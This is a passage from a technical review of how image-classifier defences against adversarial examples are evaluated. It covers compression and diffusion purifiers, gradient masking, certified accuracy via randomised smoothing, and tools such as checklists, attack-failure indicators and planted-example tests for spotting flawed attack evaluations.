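CRDR at high realism did not follow this pattern. At 4/255, attacks with true gradients left 35.88% accuracy, compared with 47.62% for the U-Net and 56.36% for the identity function. At 16/255, the U-Net attack was stronger, leaving 7.98% accuracy compared with 13.93% for true gradients. Räber and colleagues took this as a sign of masking at large budgets, but the U-Net attack ran for 100 steps and the true-gradient attack for only 10. In a separate test on 5,000 images, 100 steps with true gradients left 2.54%. CRDR's gradients are therefore useful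 to an attacker, which makes the defence's measured accuracy more credible.

Räber and colleagues also inferred that the accuracy CRDR kept at smaller budgets was genuine, because the attack could find adversarial examples at 16/255, where 400 steps left only 1.30% accuracy. This inference is too strong, because a large budget usually contains many adversarial examples and even a poor attack may find one. At 4/255 there may be only a few, which the same attack could miss. Their own 10-step attack became steadily more effective as the budget grew, yet at 4/255 it left almost twice as much accuracy as the 400-step attack did.

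Another test measured how much the loss varies around attacked images. The standard deviation was 0.054 for the classifier alone, 0.334 with CRDR at low realism and 0.316 at high realism. The similarity of the two CRDR values supports the claim that realism doesn't add gradient masking. But both are about six times the classifier's own value, so there may be masking at either setting.

Attacking high-realism CRDR with gradients from a lower realism setting also worked slightly better than using its own gradients, leaving accuracy at 21.18% rather than 23.92% at 8/255. That shouldn't happen if its own gradients are fully informative. The paper's abstract rules out gradient masking as the explanation, but its appendix says CRDR "still exhibits some gradient masking".

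Repeated compression did not strengthen the defence, contrary to the group's earlier claim. With 50 rounds of JPEG, accuracy at 8/255 was 67.92% when the attacker computed gradients through all 50 rounds, but 7.10% when the attacker computed them through only one. This is close to the 5.50% for a single round of JPEG.

### What 400 steps left

Most of the attacks in the first table used only 10 PGD steps. Räber and colleagues ran longer ones on CRDR, using 5,000 images:

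| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% | 8.56% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% | 3.12% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% | 2.42% | 8.86% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% | 1.52% | 6.46% |

With 5,000 images, the sampling error on the 19.22% accuracy at high realism is only about one point, so chance does not explain the gap between the two settings at 4/255. Part of the gap comes from clean accuracy, which was 62.02% at high realism and 46.14% at low realism. Realism still made a clear difference to how well this attack worked, since accuracy under attack was 31% of clean accuracy at high realism and 17% at low realism.

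These results don't show that the high-realism system is more robust. Both 19.22% and 7.68% are upper bounds, and a better attack might lower the first while leaving the second almost unchanged. The slow decline after 100 steps suggests that running the same attack for longer would achieve little, but ME-Net's accuracy had also levelled off before a different attack reduced it much further. The paper already includes one candidate for a better attack, which uses gradients from another realism setting but was run for only 10 steps.

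The whole project used almost 5,000 GPU hours, more than 2,000 of them on diffusion purifiers. Räber and colleagues did not repeat the experiments with different random seeds. They also left out compressors built on diffusion models, which produce the most realistic images, because attacking them would have required too much compute.

Räber and colleagues also put CRDR in front of eleven leading models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, and it lowered the accuracy of all eleven, with and without an attack. Without CRDR, the models' accuracy was between 58% and 71% under PGD at 4/255. The researchers suggest that CRDR discards details the robust models rely on, or that those models fit too closely to clean images and PGD noise.

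### A small attack on a diffusion purifier

Räber and colleagues also attacked Lee and Kim's multi-round diffusion purifier, which takes over an hour to clean 100 images. CRDR processes them in 1.5 seconds on the same graphics card.

BPDA with a U-Net failed to lower accuracy, which was 68% before the attack and 69% after it on 100 images at 8/255. Räber and colleagues suspect that the U-Net couldn't capture the large random variation in the purifier's output. This experiment alone took about 2,000 GPU hours, much of it spent producing purified images for training.

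They then shortened the purifier to nine diffusion steps, few enough to compute gradients through all of them, and ran PGD with EOT at 8/255 on 64 images that the system had classified correctly. Accuracy averaged 28.1% between PGD steps 50 and 100, and the system classified nine of the 64 images (14.1%) correctly throughout the attack. Multiplying the 28.1% average by the purifier's clean accuracy of 70.7% gives an estimated robust accuracy of 19.9%.

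Attacking 64 images took two A100 processors two days, or 16 images per processor per day. At that rate, one processor would need more than ten months to attack the 5,000 images used for CRDR. With only 64 images, the 28.1% figure could easily be off by 11 points.

The paper describes the diffusion purifier's 19.9% accuracy as only slightly above CRDR's, but CRDR's accuracy was 8.86% at the same budget and after the same 100 steps. The diffusion purifier may well be more robust than CRDR, or the evaluators may have attacked it less successfully.

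### Whether purifiers restore the image

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification moved attacked images further from the originals, contrary to the usual explanation that it moves them back. They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 and purified them with DiffPure's usual 100 steps, which raised the average ℓ2 distance from the clean image from 1.08 to 3.64. On 200 ImageNet images attacked at 4/255, the distance rose from 3.5 to 17.7.

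The same happened with random noise as small as the attack, so the effect isn't specific to adversarial perturbations. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* likewise infers from maps of purifiers' responses that purifiers mostly smooth or redirect perturbations instead of reversing them.

The purifier's own random numbers determine most of where an image ends up. Liu and Wei compared the variation in the output caused by changing the noise with the variation caused by changing the input within the attacker's budget. The first was about 170 times as large. They then fixed the noise, so that the attacker faced exactly the purifier used in the test:

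| Test | Noise unknown, one draw per step | Noise unknown, 15 draws per step | Noise known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full gradients | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet, BPDA | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

The CIFAR-10 result broadly agrees with the 16.80% that Liu and colleagues found when the attacker knew all the noise. But the fall from 71.9% exaggerates the effect of knowing the noise, because longer attacks with more draws had already brought similar purifiers below 50% without that knowledge. The ImageNet figures are even weaker evidence. Full gradients required too much computation on ImageNet (the CIFAR-10 attacks alone took ten days on one processor), and BPDA works poorly on diffusion purifiers.

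Liu and Wei attribute any robustness above the last column's figures to gradient masking. They argue that EOT finds a perturbation for the average purifier, but that perturbation then has to work on a single random draw. Its direction had a correlation of only 0.17 with the best attack on that draw. But an attacker who can't predict the noise can't compute that best attack, so part of the protection may be real.

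For the accuracy that remains when the noise is known, Liu and Wei offer an explanation that doesn't require restoration. With the random numbers r fixed, they measure how much the purifier shrinks a small perturbation η:

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{\lVert g_r(x+\eta) - g_r(x)\rVert}{\lVert \eta\rVert}.$$

For DiffPure's settings on CIFAR-10, this compression rate averaged 0.231, so two inputs 1 apart come out about 0.23 apart on average, although purification moves both much further from the original. If a classifier fails when an image changes by 0.3 in some direction, the attacker needs a change of about 1.3 before purification, assuming the purifier shrinks that direction by the average amount.

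Liu and Wei used the compression rate and the smallest perturbations that fool the classifier to predict 26.0% accuracy with the noise known, close to the measured 23.7%. They predicted 40.9% for one variant of the purifier and measured 34.9%, and predicted 10.6% for another and measured 10.9%. They have not yet tested their ImageNet predictions. Compression might also explain CRDR's results without giving realism any special role. Measuring CRDR's compression rate at each realism setting would test this directly.

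### Why image quality is no substitute for robust accuracy

Papers on restoration often report the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, of the cleaned images. For pixel values from 0 to 255, it is

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the average squared difference from the original. A higher value means a closer match. An attack at 8/255 can't raise the MSE above 64, so an attacked image always scores at least 30 decibels, even if the classifier gets every such image wrong.

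Liu and Wei's average distances correspond to a PSNR of about 34 decibels for the attacked CIFAR-10 images and 24 for the purified ones. By this measure, purification made the images much worse, although it made the classifier harder to fool. PSNR gives every pixel error the same weight, but a classifier can be very sensitive to one pattern of errors and almost unaffected by another of the same size. The structural similarity index, which is designed to match human judgement better, also fell from 0.965 to 0.796.

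Realism scores have the same problem. Researchers usually estimate realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two collections of images through a neural network's internal responses. A lower FID means the collections are more alike. Liu and Wei tested a purifier that skips the initial noise and only runs the reverse process. As the number of steps rose from 20 to 150, its FID worsened from 0.150 to 0.201, while its accuracy with the noise known rose from 3.5% to 43.0%. For the standard purifier, FID and accuracy improved together over the same range. The test used small CIFAR-10 images, so it doesn't refute the findings on CRDR, but it shows that realism doesn't predict robustness for purifiers in general.

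### Realistic pictures with the wrong label

Räber and colleagues suggest that a compressor with perfect realism would be an ideal defence, because it would turn every input into a natural image. Kassis and colleagues had argued that an attack through a diffusion purifier steers the purifier towards outputs that the classifier mislabels. Both can be right if the mislabelled outputs look natural, and pictures in *Keep It Real* suggest that they can. The attack through high-realism CRDR changed the texture that the decoder added, and the results still looked realistic to people.

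Realistic reconstruction may limit the attacker to changes that follow the structure of the picture, which would explain why the attacks on CRDR needed more steps and larger budgets. Liu and Wei's theory similarly predicts that a diffusion model strongly shrinks changes that lead away from natural images but largely preserves changes from one natural image to another, which would limit what purification can do.

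Smooth perturbations are an obvious way to exploit this because they stay closer to natural image statistics. *TARO* (2026) repeated the smooth-filter attack of Kassis and colleagues on CIFAR-10, and the accuracy of a version of DiffPure fell to 0.0%. The paper's own purifier was substantially more robust, including against examples made for DiffPure.

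## Denoising with a proof: certified accuracy instead of attacks

Attacks can show that a denoising defence fails, but not that it works. One family of denoising defences comes with a proof that no perturbation up to a certain length can change the label the defence gives an image. A defence's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly and for which it has such a proof.

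### Voting over noisy copies

The method is called randomised smoothing, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave it its standard form. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. With a denoiser g in front of the classifier f, the smoothed system F is

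$$F(x) = \arg\max_c\; \Pr\left[f(g(x+z)) = c\right], \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let p_A be the probability that one noisy copy receives the winning label. If p_A is above one half, F gives the same label to every image whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

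The inverse normal function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because a normally distributed number has a 90% chance of falling below its mean plus 1.28 standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, R is about 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof looks for the least favourable classifier. Among all classifiers that give the winning label to 90% of the noisy copies, the easiest to attack has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation, 0.64 away from x. A perturbation δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies towards this boundary, so the winning label keeps a probability of at least

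$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

A perturbation of length 0.3 leaves the winning class with at least 75% of the vote. At 0.64 the guaranteed share drops to 50%, and beyond that the winner may change. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

### Counting the votes

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the evaluator estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 draws to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for p_A, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that is too large. If 9,000 of 10,000 draws give the winning label, for example, the lower limit is about 0.89 and R is 0.61, rather than the 0.64 that p_A = 0.9 would give. If the limit is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

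The number of draws also caps the radius. Even if all 10,000 draws agree, R can't exceed about 3.2σ, and 100,000 draws raise the cap only to 3.8σ. Certifying one ImageNet picture with 100,000 draws took 110 seconds. Predicting a label without a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 draws, although the system abstained on 12% of images.

### From custom denoisers to a diffusion model

Ordinary classifiers make many mistakes on noisy pictures, which keeps p_A low, so Cohen and colleagues trained their classifier on them. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) left the classifier unchanged and trained a denoiser to go in front of it. The proof still holds because it applies to any function that labels the noisy copies. At a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, the denoiser raised an ordinary ResNet-50's certified accuracy from 4% to 33%. A denoiser trained without access to the classifier's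 gradients raised it to 31%.

Earlier denoisers, such as the guided denoiser, had to remove a pattern that the attacker could redesign in response. This one only has to remove random noise that the defender added. Some of the attacker's perturbation may survive the denoising, but the proof allows for that.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model, which had already learned to remove this kind of noise at many levels. They only had to find the level t at which the model's noise matches the noise that smoothing adds:

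$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}.$$

In this formula, σ has to be on the diffusion model's pixel scale of −1 to 1, so noise of 0.5 on the 0–1 scale becomes 1.0, and α_t is 0.5. DiffPure's usual setting on CIFAR-10 adds a third as much noise, about 0.17 on the 0–1 scale.

Carlini and colleagues ran the diffusion model once per noisy copy instead of removing the noise step by step. A single pass gives a blurred but mostly faithful picture. The full random process gives a sharper one but adds false details that can make the picture look like a different object, and classifiers were less accurate on these pictures. Realism was a disadvantage here, although it seemed to help the compressor CRDR under attack.

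More denoising steps can help if they add no new noise. A deterministic process that ran the diffusion model 35 times raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 64% to 73% at σ = 0.5. Repeating this for thousands of draws would take a lot of compute.

### Certified accuracy by radius

Two studies improved on this design. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained one network to denoise and classify in a single pass. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, addressed the traces that remain when a diffusion model misjudges the noise. They used a search similar to PGD to find noise that the model handled especially badly, then fine-tuned the classifier on the resulting images.

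The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at four Euclidean radii.

| Source | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | Draws per image | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% | 100,000 | 500 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Lei and colleagues | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | – | 100,000 | 500 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% | 10,000 | 100 |

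The last row has the highest figures at every radius, but with 100 images, chance can shift a result by about nine points. Its lead over Carlini and colleagues at radius 0.5 could therefore be luck, while its lead at 3.0 is too large to be explained by chance.

No single system achieves all the figures in a row of the table, because researchers choose the best noise level for each radius. The 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues report comes from σ = 0.25, where R cannot exceed 0.8, so the same system certifies nothing at a radius of 1.0. Their 29.5% comes from σ = 1.0, which lowers clean accuracy to 60.0%. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) eases this trade-off by choosing a noise level for each image. The guarantee still holds if that noise level stays constant in the area around the image.

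On CIFAR-10, the best system also depends on the radius. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% accuracy at radius 0.5 and 35.5% at radius 1.0 with a fine-tuned classifier, while Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 62.8% and 46.6% with a different classifier. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the leading methods in an established benchmark. It describes its ImageNet results only as competitive, and its strongest baseline there is still the 2022 method of Carlini and colleagues.

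### Why gradient masking can't inflate the score

The certification procedure only runs the system forwards and counts labels. Masked gradients can make PGD fail, but they don't change the label counts. A poor denoiser lowers p_A and therefore the certified radius.

An evaluator who uses too few noise draws gets a smaller certified radius and a lower certified accuracy, whereas running too few steps of an attack makes a defence look more robust.

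Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and clean accuracy is an upper bound. The system that Carlini and colleagues tested at σ = 0.25 had a clean accuracy of 82.8% and a certified accuracy of 71.1% at a radius of 0.5, so its robust accuracy at that radius must lie between those figures, apart from sampling error. An attack could lower the upper bound, but no future attack can reduce robust accuracy below 71.1%. DiffPure's original figure of 70.64%, by contrast, was an upper bound, and later attacks lowered it by more than 20 points.

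An image without a certificate may still be robust. The true p_A may be higher than its estimated lower bound, and the real classifier is usually less fragile than the worst one the proof allows for.

The remaining sources of false certificates are programming errors and unlucky draws. *LipNeXt* (2026), which certifies networks without randomness, argues that even a 0.1% chance of error is unacceptable where security is critical, and that lowering it takes many more draws. However, more draws matter mainly for radii near the cap. When 9,000 out of 10,000 draws agree, reducing the chance of error from 0.1% to one in a million with the same draws only lowers R from 0.61 to about 0.60.

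### Euclidean length and changes per pixel

These radii are not comparable with the budget of 8/255 in most tests of purifiers. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 produces a perturbation of length

$$\sqrt{3072} \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 1.74,$$

which is far beyond 0.64. To certify 1.74 with σ = 0.5, more than 99.97% of noisy copies would have to receive the winning label.

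Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a rule for converting between norms. For an image with d values, a Euclidean radius R guarantees protection against any change of up to R/√d per value. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.64 covers changes of about 2.9/255 per value, or 2.9 brightness levels. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a radius of 0.5 covers only about a third of a level per value. Even a radius of 3.0 covers slightly less than two levels.

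The Euclidean guarantee includes attacks that the per-pixel budget excludes, such as a perturbation of length 0.64 that changes a single value by 163 levels out of 255. Neither kind of budget contains the other, so accuracy under one doesn't establish accuracy under the other.

### Small radii and certified mistakes

Kassis and colleagues object that an attack can exceed the certified radius and still be invisible to people. Cullen and colleagues agree that current radii are often too small to rule out imperceptible changes, and add that certificates may not cover rotations or shifts of the image. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues, however, that resistance to small, norm-bounded changes is a minimum requirement for safety-critical uses, and that a proof ends the cycle of defences and stronger attacks. The two positions are compatible if the developer states the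 norm and the radius.

Cullen and colleagues also point out that a system can certify a wrong label. If an attacker moves an image further than R, it may land where 90% of noisy copies receive the same wrong label, and the procedure will then certify that label with a radius of 0.64. Certified accuracy on a test set avoids this problem because it counts only correct labels. In use, nobody knows the correct label, so a certificate shows only that an attacker who stayed within R didn't change the system's answer.

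They acknowledge the counterargument that partial protection is better than none, but worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other precautions. They also recommend showing certificates only to trusted users, since an attacker can use the radii to rule out regions that can't contain adversarial examples and search elsewhere.

### Paying for thousands of draws

Lei and colleagues measured how long it takes to certify one ImageNet image with 10,000 noise samples on one A800 GPU. The method of Carlini and colleagues took 3 minutes 52 seconds, even with a smaller classifier than in the original paper. A version with several denoising steps and extra voting took over 52 minutes. The fastest network Lei and colleagues trained took 6 seconds.

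The draws are independent, so they can run in parallel on many processors. A developer can also certify a test set once and then use about 100 draws for each everyday prediction. But Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius may be able to bring the vote close to a tie, making a system that uses few draws abstain.

Some newer methods save computation but follow the original proof less closely. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) estimates from one forward pass how the network would respond to noise, then draws samples from that estimate. This cuts the computation needed for certification almost tenfold, and by up to 494 times on small devices. But the confidence limit covers only sampling errors, not errors in the estimate. The estimate treats most of the network as linear, which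 the paper justifies for small noise, but noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 28 on a CIFAR-10 image. The claim that the method preserves the formal guarantee therefore needs more support than the original theorem gives.

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for less computation. They replace most of the certification with a quick check and use a sample of clean images to set how strict it must be. The check can approve an input whose label an attack has changed, but on average this happens for at most 5% of all inputs. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, the check approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for full certification. It needed 51 forward passes per image instead of 2,000, including 50 for the vote that chose the label. Because the 5% limit is an average over many inputs, it does not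 guarantee that any particular approved image is robust.

### Why a single purification has no certificate

The certificate applies to the label that wins the vote over all possible noise, so it doesn't cover a purifier that cleans an image once and classifies the result. With p_A = 0.9, a single draw is wrong up to 10% of the time even without an attack. At σ = 0.5, a perturbation slightly shorter than 0.64 could raise that error rate to almost 50% without changing the winning label.

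DiffPure starts by adding Gaussian noise, as the theorem requires, so the theorem would apply to a majority vote over its random draws. At DiffPure's usual noise level, a p_A of 0.9 would give a radius of only about 0.2. The majority votes in the attack tests used at most 128 draws and came with no certified radius. Carlini and colleagues call DiffPure's results under attack "orthogonal" to their own, and their certificates neither confirm nor contradict DiffPure's accuracy at 8/255.

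## Checklists and tests of whether the attack itself failed

Most restoration defences have no certificate guaranteeing robustness against any future attack, so their developers have to rely on attacks to test them. To judge whether a failed attack was strong enough to count as evidence of robustness, researchers have used written checklists, measurements taken while the attack runs, and models with a known weakness.

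### The 2019 checklist

The main checklist is *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, by Carlini and colleagues, several of whom had broken defences from 2017 and 2018. They ask developers to begin with a precise threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Without one, nobody can design an experiment that would refute the developer's claim. An attack must also stay within the threat model to refute the claim. If a developer claims robustness to changes of up to 8/255, an attack that needs 16/255 doesn't refute it, though it may show that the defence has little practical use.

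The attack should then run through the whole system, from the raw input to the final label. This exposes the flaw in evaluations like the guided denoiser's, in which the developers attacked only the classifier.

To catch attacks that stop too early, the evaluator plots success against the number of steps and checks that doubling the steps makes no difference. With perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks usually level off within 1,000 steps, but black-box attacks may need over 100,000, and one white-box attack needed a million. Carlini and colleagues see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. The check doesn't catch an attack that follows a poor gradient, as the first tests of ME-Net showed.

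A plot of accuracy against perturbation budget can expose a broken attack by showing impossible results. An attacker who may change every pixel value by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any image the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. On MNIST, the median Euclidean distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is below 9, so a developer who reports that attacks typically need a larger change has made a mistake.

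Gradient-free attacks and transfer attacks help detect masked gradients, and the evaluator should compare their results with the gradient attack's on each image. But gradient-free attacks did poorly against randomised models in 2019, so their failure against a random purifier is weak evidence of robustness. For such defences, Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the random numbers first, and an attack that still fails probably contains an error.

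They also ask for the worst result on each image, because different attacks may fool different images. If c_a(x) is 1 when the system still labels image x correctly after attack a, and 0 otherwise, the accuracy over n images is

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\min_{a}\, c_a(x_i).$$

Suppose one attack fools the classifier on images 1 to 5 out of ten, and another fools it on images 4 to 8. Each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, but together they leave 20%.

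Finally, developers should release their code, the trained model and a one-line command that runs the whole defence, so that others can find mistakes the developers missed. In the 2018 re-tests, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues counted only one paper that re-tested published defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

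They warn that the items are "neither necessary nor sufficient". A completely ineffective defence could probably satisfy all of them, while adversarial training, one of the strongest defences known, did not. They included each item because it would have exposed a mistake in several real evaluations, and they expected later evaluations to contain different mistakes.

### A defence that passes the five warning signs

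Many developers used a shorter list, the five warning signs of masked gradients that Athalye and colleagues published in 2018. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that treated the absence of all five signs as enough to rule out masking. Its counterexample is Parametric Noise Injection (PNI), whose developers had found none of the signs. PNI adds random noise to a network's weights or internal values and learns the noise strength during adversarial training. The noise hinders an attacker in much the same way as a random cleaning step, although PNI does not clean the input.

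Popovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes and fine-tuned DeiT-S, a transformer, on all 1,000, both with and without PNI. They attacked each network with ten PGD steps and five restarts. They then repeated the attack on the noisy networks with EOT, averaging the gradient over 25 draws for ResNet-50 and five for DeiT-S. These are the results for noise in the weights, with one noise strength per layer:

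| Network and budget | No noise, PGD | PNI, PGD | PNI, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

In all 16 combinations of network, budget and noise type tested, PNI seemed to make the network more robust under ordinary PGD, but EOT showed that it had made the network less robust.

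The five signs mostly detect gradients that are close to useless. PNI's gradients are noisy but still point in roughly the right direction, so ten steps work better than one and a larger budget still helps the attacker. The noise weakens the attack enough that a loss of six percentage points looks like a gain of ten. Croce and colleagues recommend comparing the defended network with the same network undefended, but this also gives the wrong result for PNI if the evaluator uses only ordinary PGD.

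Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the test, though they accept that the test would still miss some masking. The 2019 checklist already included averaging over a defence's randomness, so a developer who followed that longer list would probably have found the problem.

### Measuring where an attack went wrong

In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues argue that researchers mostly neglected the 2019 advice because it was hard to apply. They therefore tried to automate part of the diagnosis with six indicators computed from the attack itself.

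| What goes wrong | What triggers the indicator | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| Noisy gradient | The loss varies sharply between nearby inputs | EOT |
| Discarded success | An earlier image fooled the model but the final one doesn't | Return the best image |
| Early stop | The loss is still improving near the end | More steps or a larger step size |
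| Poor stand-in | The image fools the stand-in model but not the real system | Attack every part of the defence |
| Stuck search | An attack with no budget limit fails | Change the loss function |

To detect a noisy gradient, the program compares the loss L₀ at the input with the losses L₁, …, L_s at 100 random points very close to it:

$$V(x) = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\right|,\;1\right).$$

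The indicator triggers when V reaches 10%. V averaged 41% and 100% for the two tested models with noisy gradients and about 3% or less for the others, so the exact threshold hardly matters.

For an attack that minimises its loss, the early-stop indicator tracks the lowest loss found so far. It divides the improvement over the last ten steps by the improvement over the whole attack, and triggers if the result is at least 1%. If the lowest loss fell from 5.0 to 2.0 in total and from 2.3 to 2.0 in the last ten steps, the result is 10%, so the attack should run for longer.

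Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to the flawed evaluations of seven defences, using 100 test inputs for each. At least one indicator triggered in every evaluation. Repairing the attacks lowered the defences' accuracies from between 32% and 95% to between 0% and 9%. No indicator triggered for sound attacks on an undefended network and an adversarially trained one.

One of the seven combined JPEG compression with a layer that distorts the classifier's gradients. JPEG's developers had attacked the network without the compression, using a method that looks for the smallest successful perturbation. Such a perturbation barely changes the label, so a slight disturbance from JPEG can undo it. Pintor and colleagues used BPDA and made the classifier as confident as possible in a wrong label, which lowered accuracy from 74% to 1%. (Their text gives 0.01%, which is impossible with 100 images.)

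Another defence applied random geometric transformations to the image. Ten steps of PGD left 32% accuracy, and the indicators for noisy gradients, discarded successes and early stops all triggered. Repairing the attack reduced accuracy to 0%, whereas two automatic attacks without EOT each left 12%.

The PGD code in four of the most popular attack libraries (CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks) returned the last image even if only an earlier one had fooled the model, so it discarded successful attacks. Returning the best image fixes this for a deterministic model, but for a randomised defence the evaluator also has to test that image on new random draws of the defence.

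Pintor and colleagues compare the indicators to software tests, which can reveal known faults but can't prove that a program has none. None of the six directly measures whether a gradient is accurate. The adjoint gradients that made DiffPure look too robust were neither zero nor missing, so the gradient indicator would not have caught them. Fixing a poor stand-in or a stuck search still requires a person to design a better attack.

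The indicators may also raise false alarms. Pintor and colleagues examined six recently published robust models, found that an attack with no limit on perturbation size failed on some images for every model, and called the models' evaluations unreliable. But they didn't present a stronger attack that lowered the models' accuracy. An attack that gets stuck far from the original image may still work well within a perturbation limit of 8/255.

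### Planting an adversarial example

Carlini and colleagues had suggested trying any new attack on a deliberately insecure model. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, developed this into a test that keeps most of the defence intact. For each test image, the evaluator

1. keeps the whole defended system except the classifier's last layer;
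2. draws 999 random images within the budget, and one more that changes every pixel value by the full budget;
3. trains a new last layer to give the original and the 999 images one label and the remaining image another;
4. moves the boundary between the labels very close to that last image, so that few other images share its label;
5. runs the original attack on the new model.

The planted image is an adversarial example by construction, so an attack that finds none has missed it. The score is the share of images for which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 0.95. The evaluator also tries random search on the same models. If random guesses often succeed, the test is too easy to be a useful check on the attack.

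Zimmermann and colleagues tested the original evaluations of 13 published defences on 512 CIFAR-10 images, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Better attacks had already broken nine of the 11 defences concerned, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

One defence was a training method with a reported accuracy of 60.15%. Its developers' attack found a planted example only 4% of the time, because the code had left some layers in training mode and the network's behaviour changed during the attack. Correcting this and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 let the attack find a planted example every time and reduced the defence's accuracy to at most 1%.

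The other was a detector that rejects suspicious images. An attack could pass the ordinary test while ignoring the detector, because the detector might accept nearly every image in the simplified task. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore added an inverted test, in which the attack has to find an image that the detector rejects. The original attack scored 0.26 on the ordinary test and 0.63 on the inverted one. A new attack that accounted for the detector scored 0.99 and cut accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

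Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the developers aimed the attack away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't detect this flaw because its two-label model makes no mistakes on the original images. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

Four attacks that had broken defences also failed the test. One was the attack on mixup inference by Tramèr and colleagues, who had expected a longer version to do better. An attack that fails the test can still refute a robustness claim by finding adversarial examples, but if it finds none, that is poor evidence for the claim.

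*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) applied the test to a newer defence that classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from different layers. The defence's developers had shown that an unlimited attack aimed at "cat" produced cat-like features, which seemed to rule out masked gradients. But the developers' evaluation found the planted example only 60% of the time.

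Zhang and colleagues suspected that the step combining the layers' predictions was weakening attacks. They built their attack on a version that simply averaged the predictions, used EOT to handle the random noise, and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the real defence. At 8/255 on 100 CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 61.8% under AutoAttack and 11.3% under their attack.

An earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' re-test had a bug that made the defence look weaker than it was. The attack ran in stages and measured each stage's budget from the previous stage's output, so the total change could be ten times the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the mistake. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the finished images and checking them with a separate program that uses the original images and the original defence.

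### Practice in 2025 and 2026

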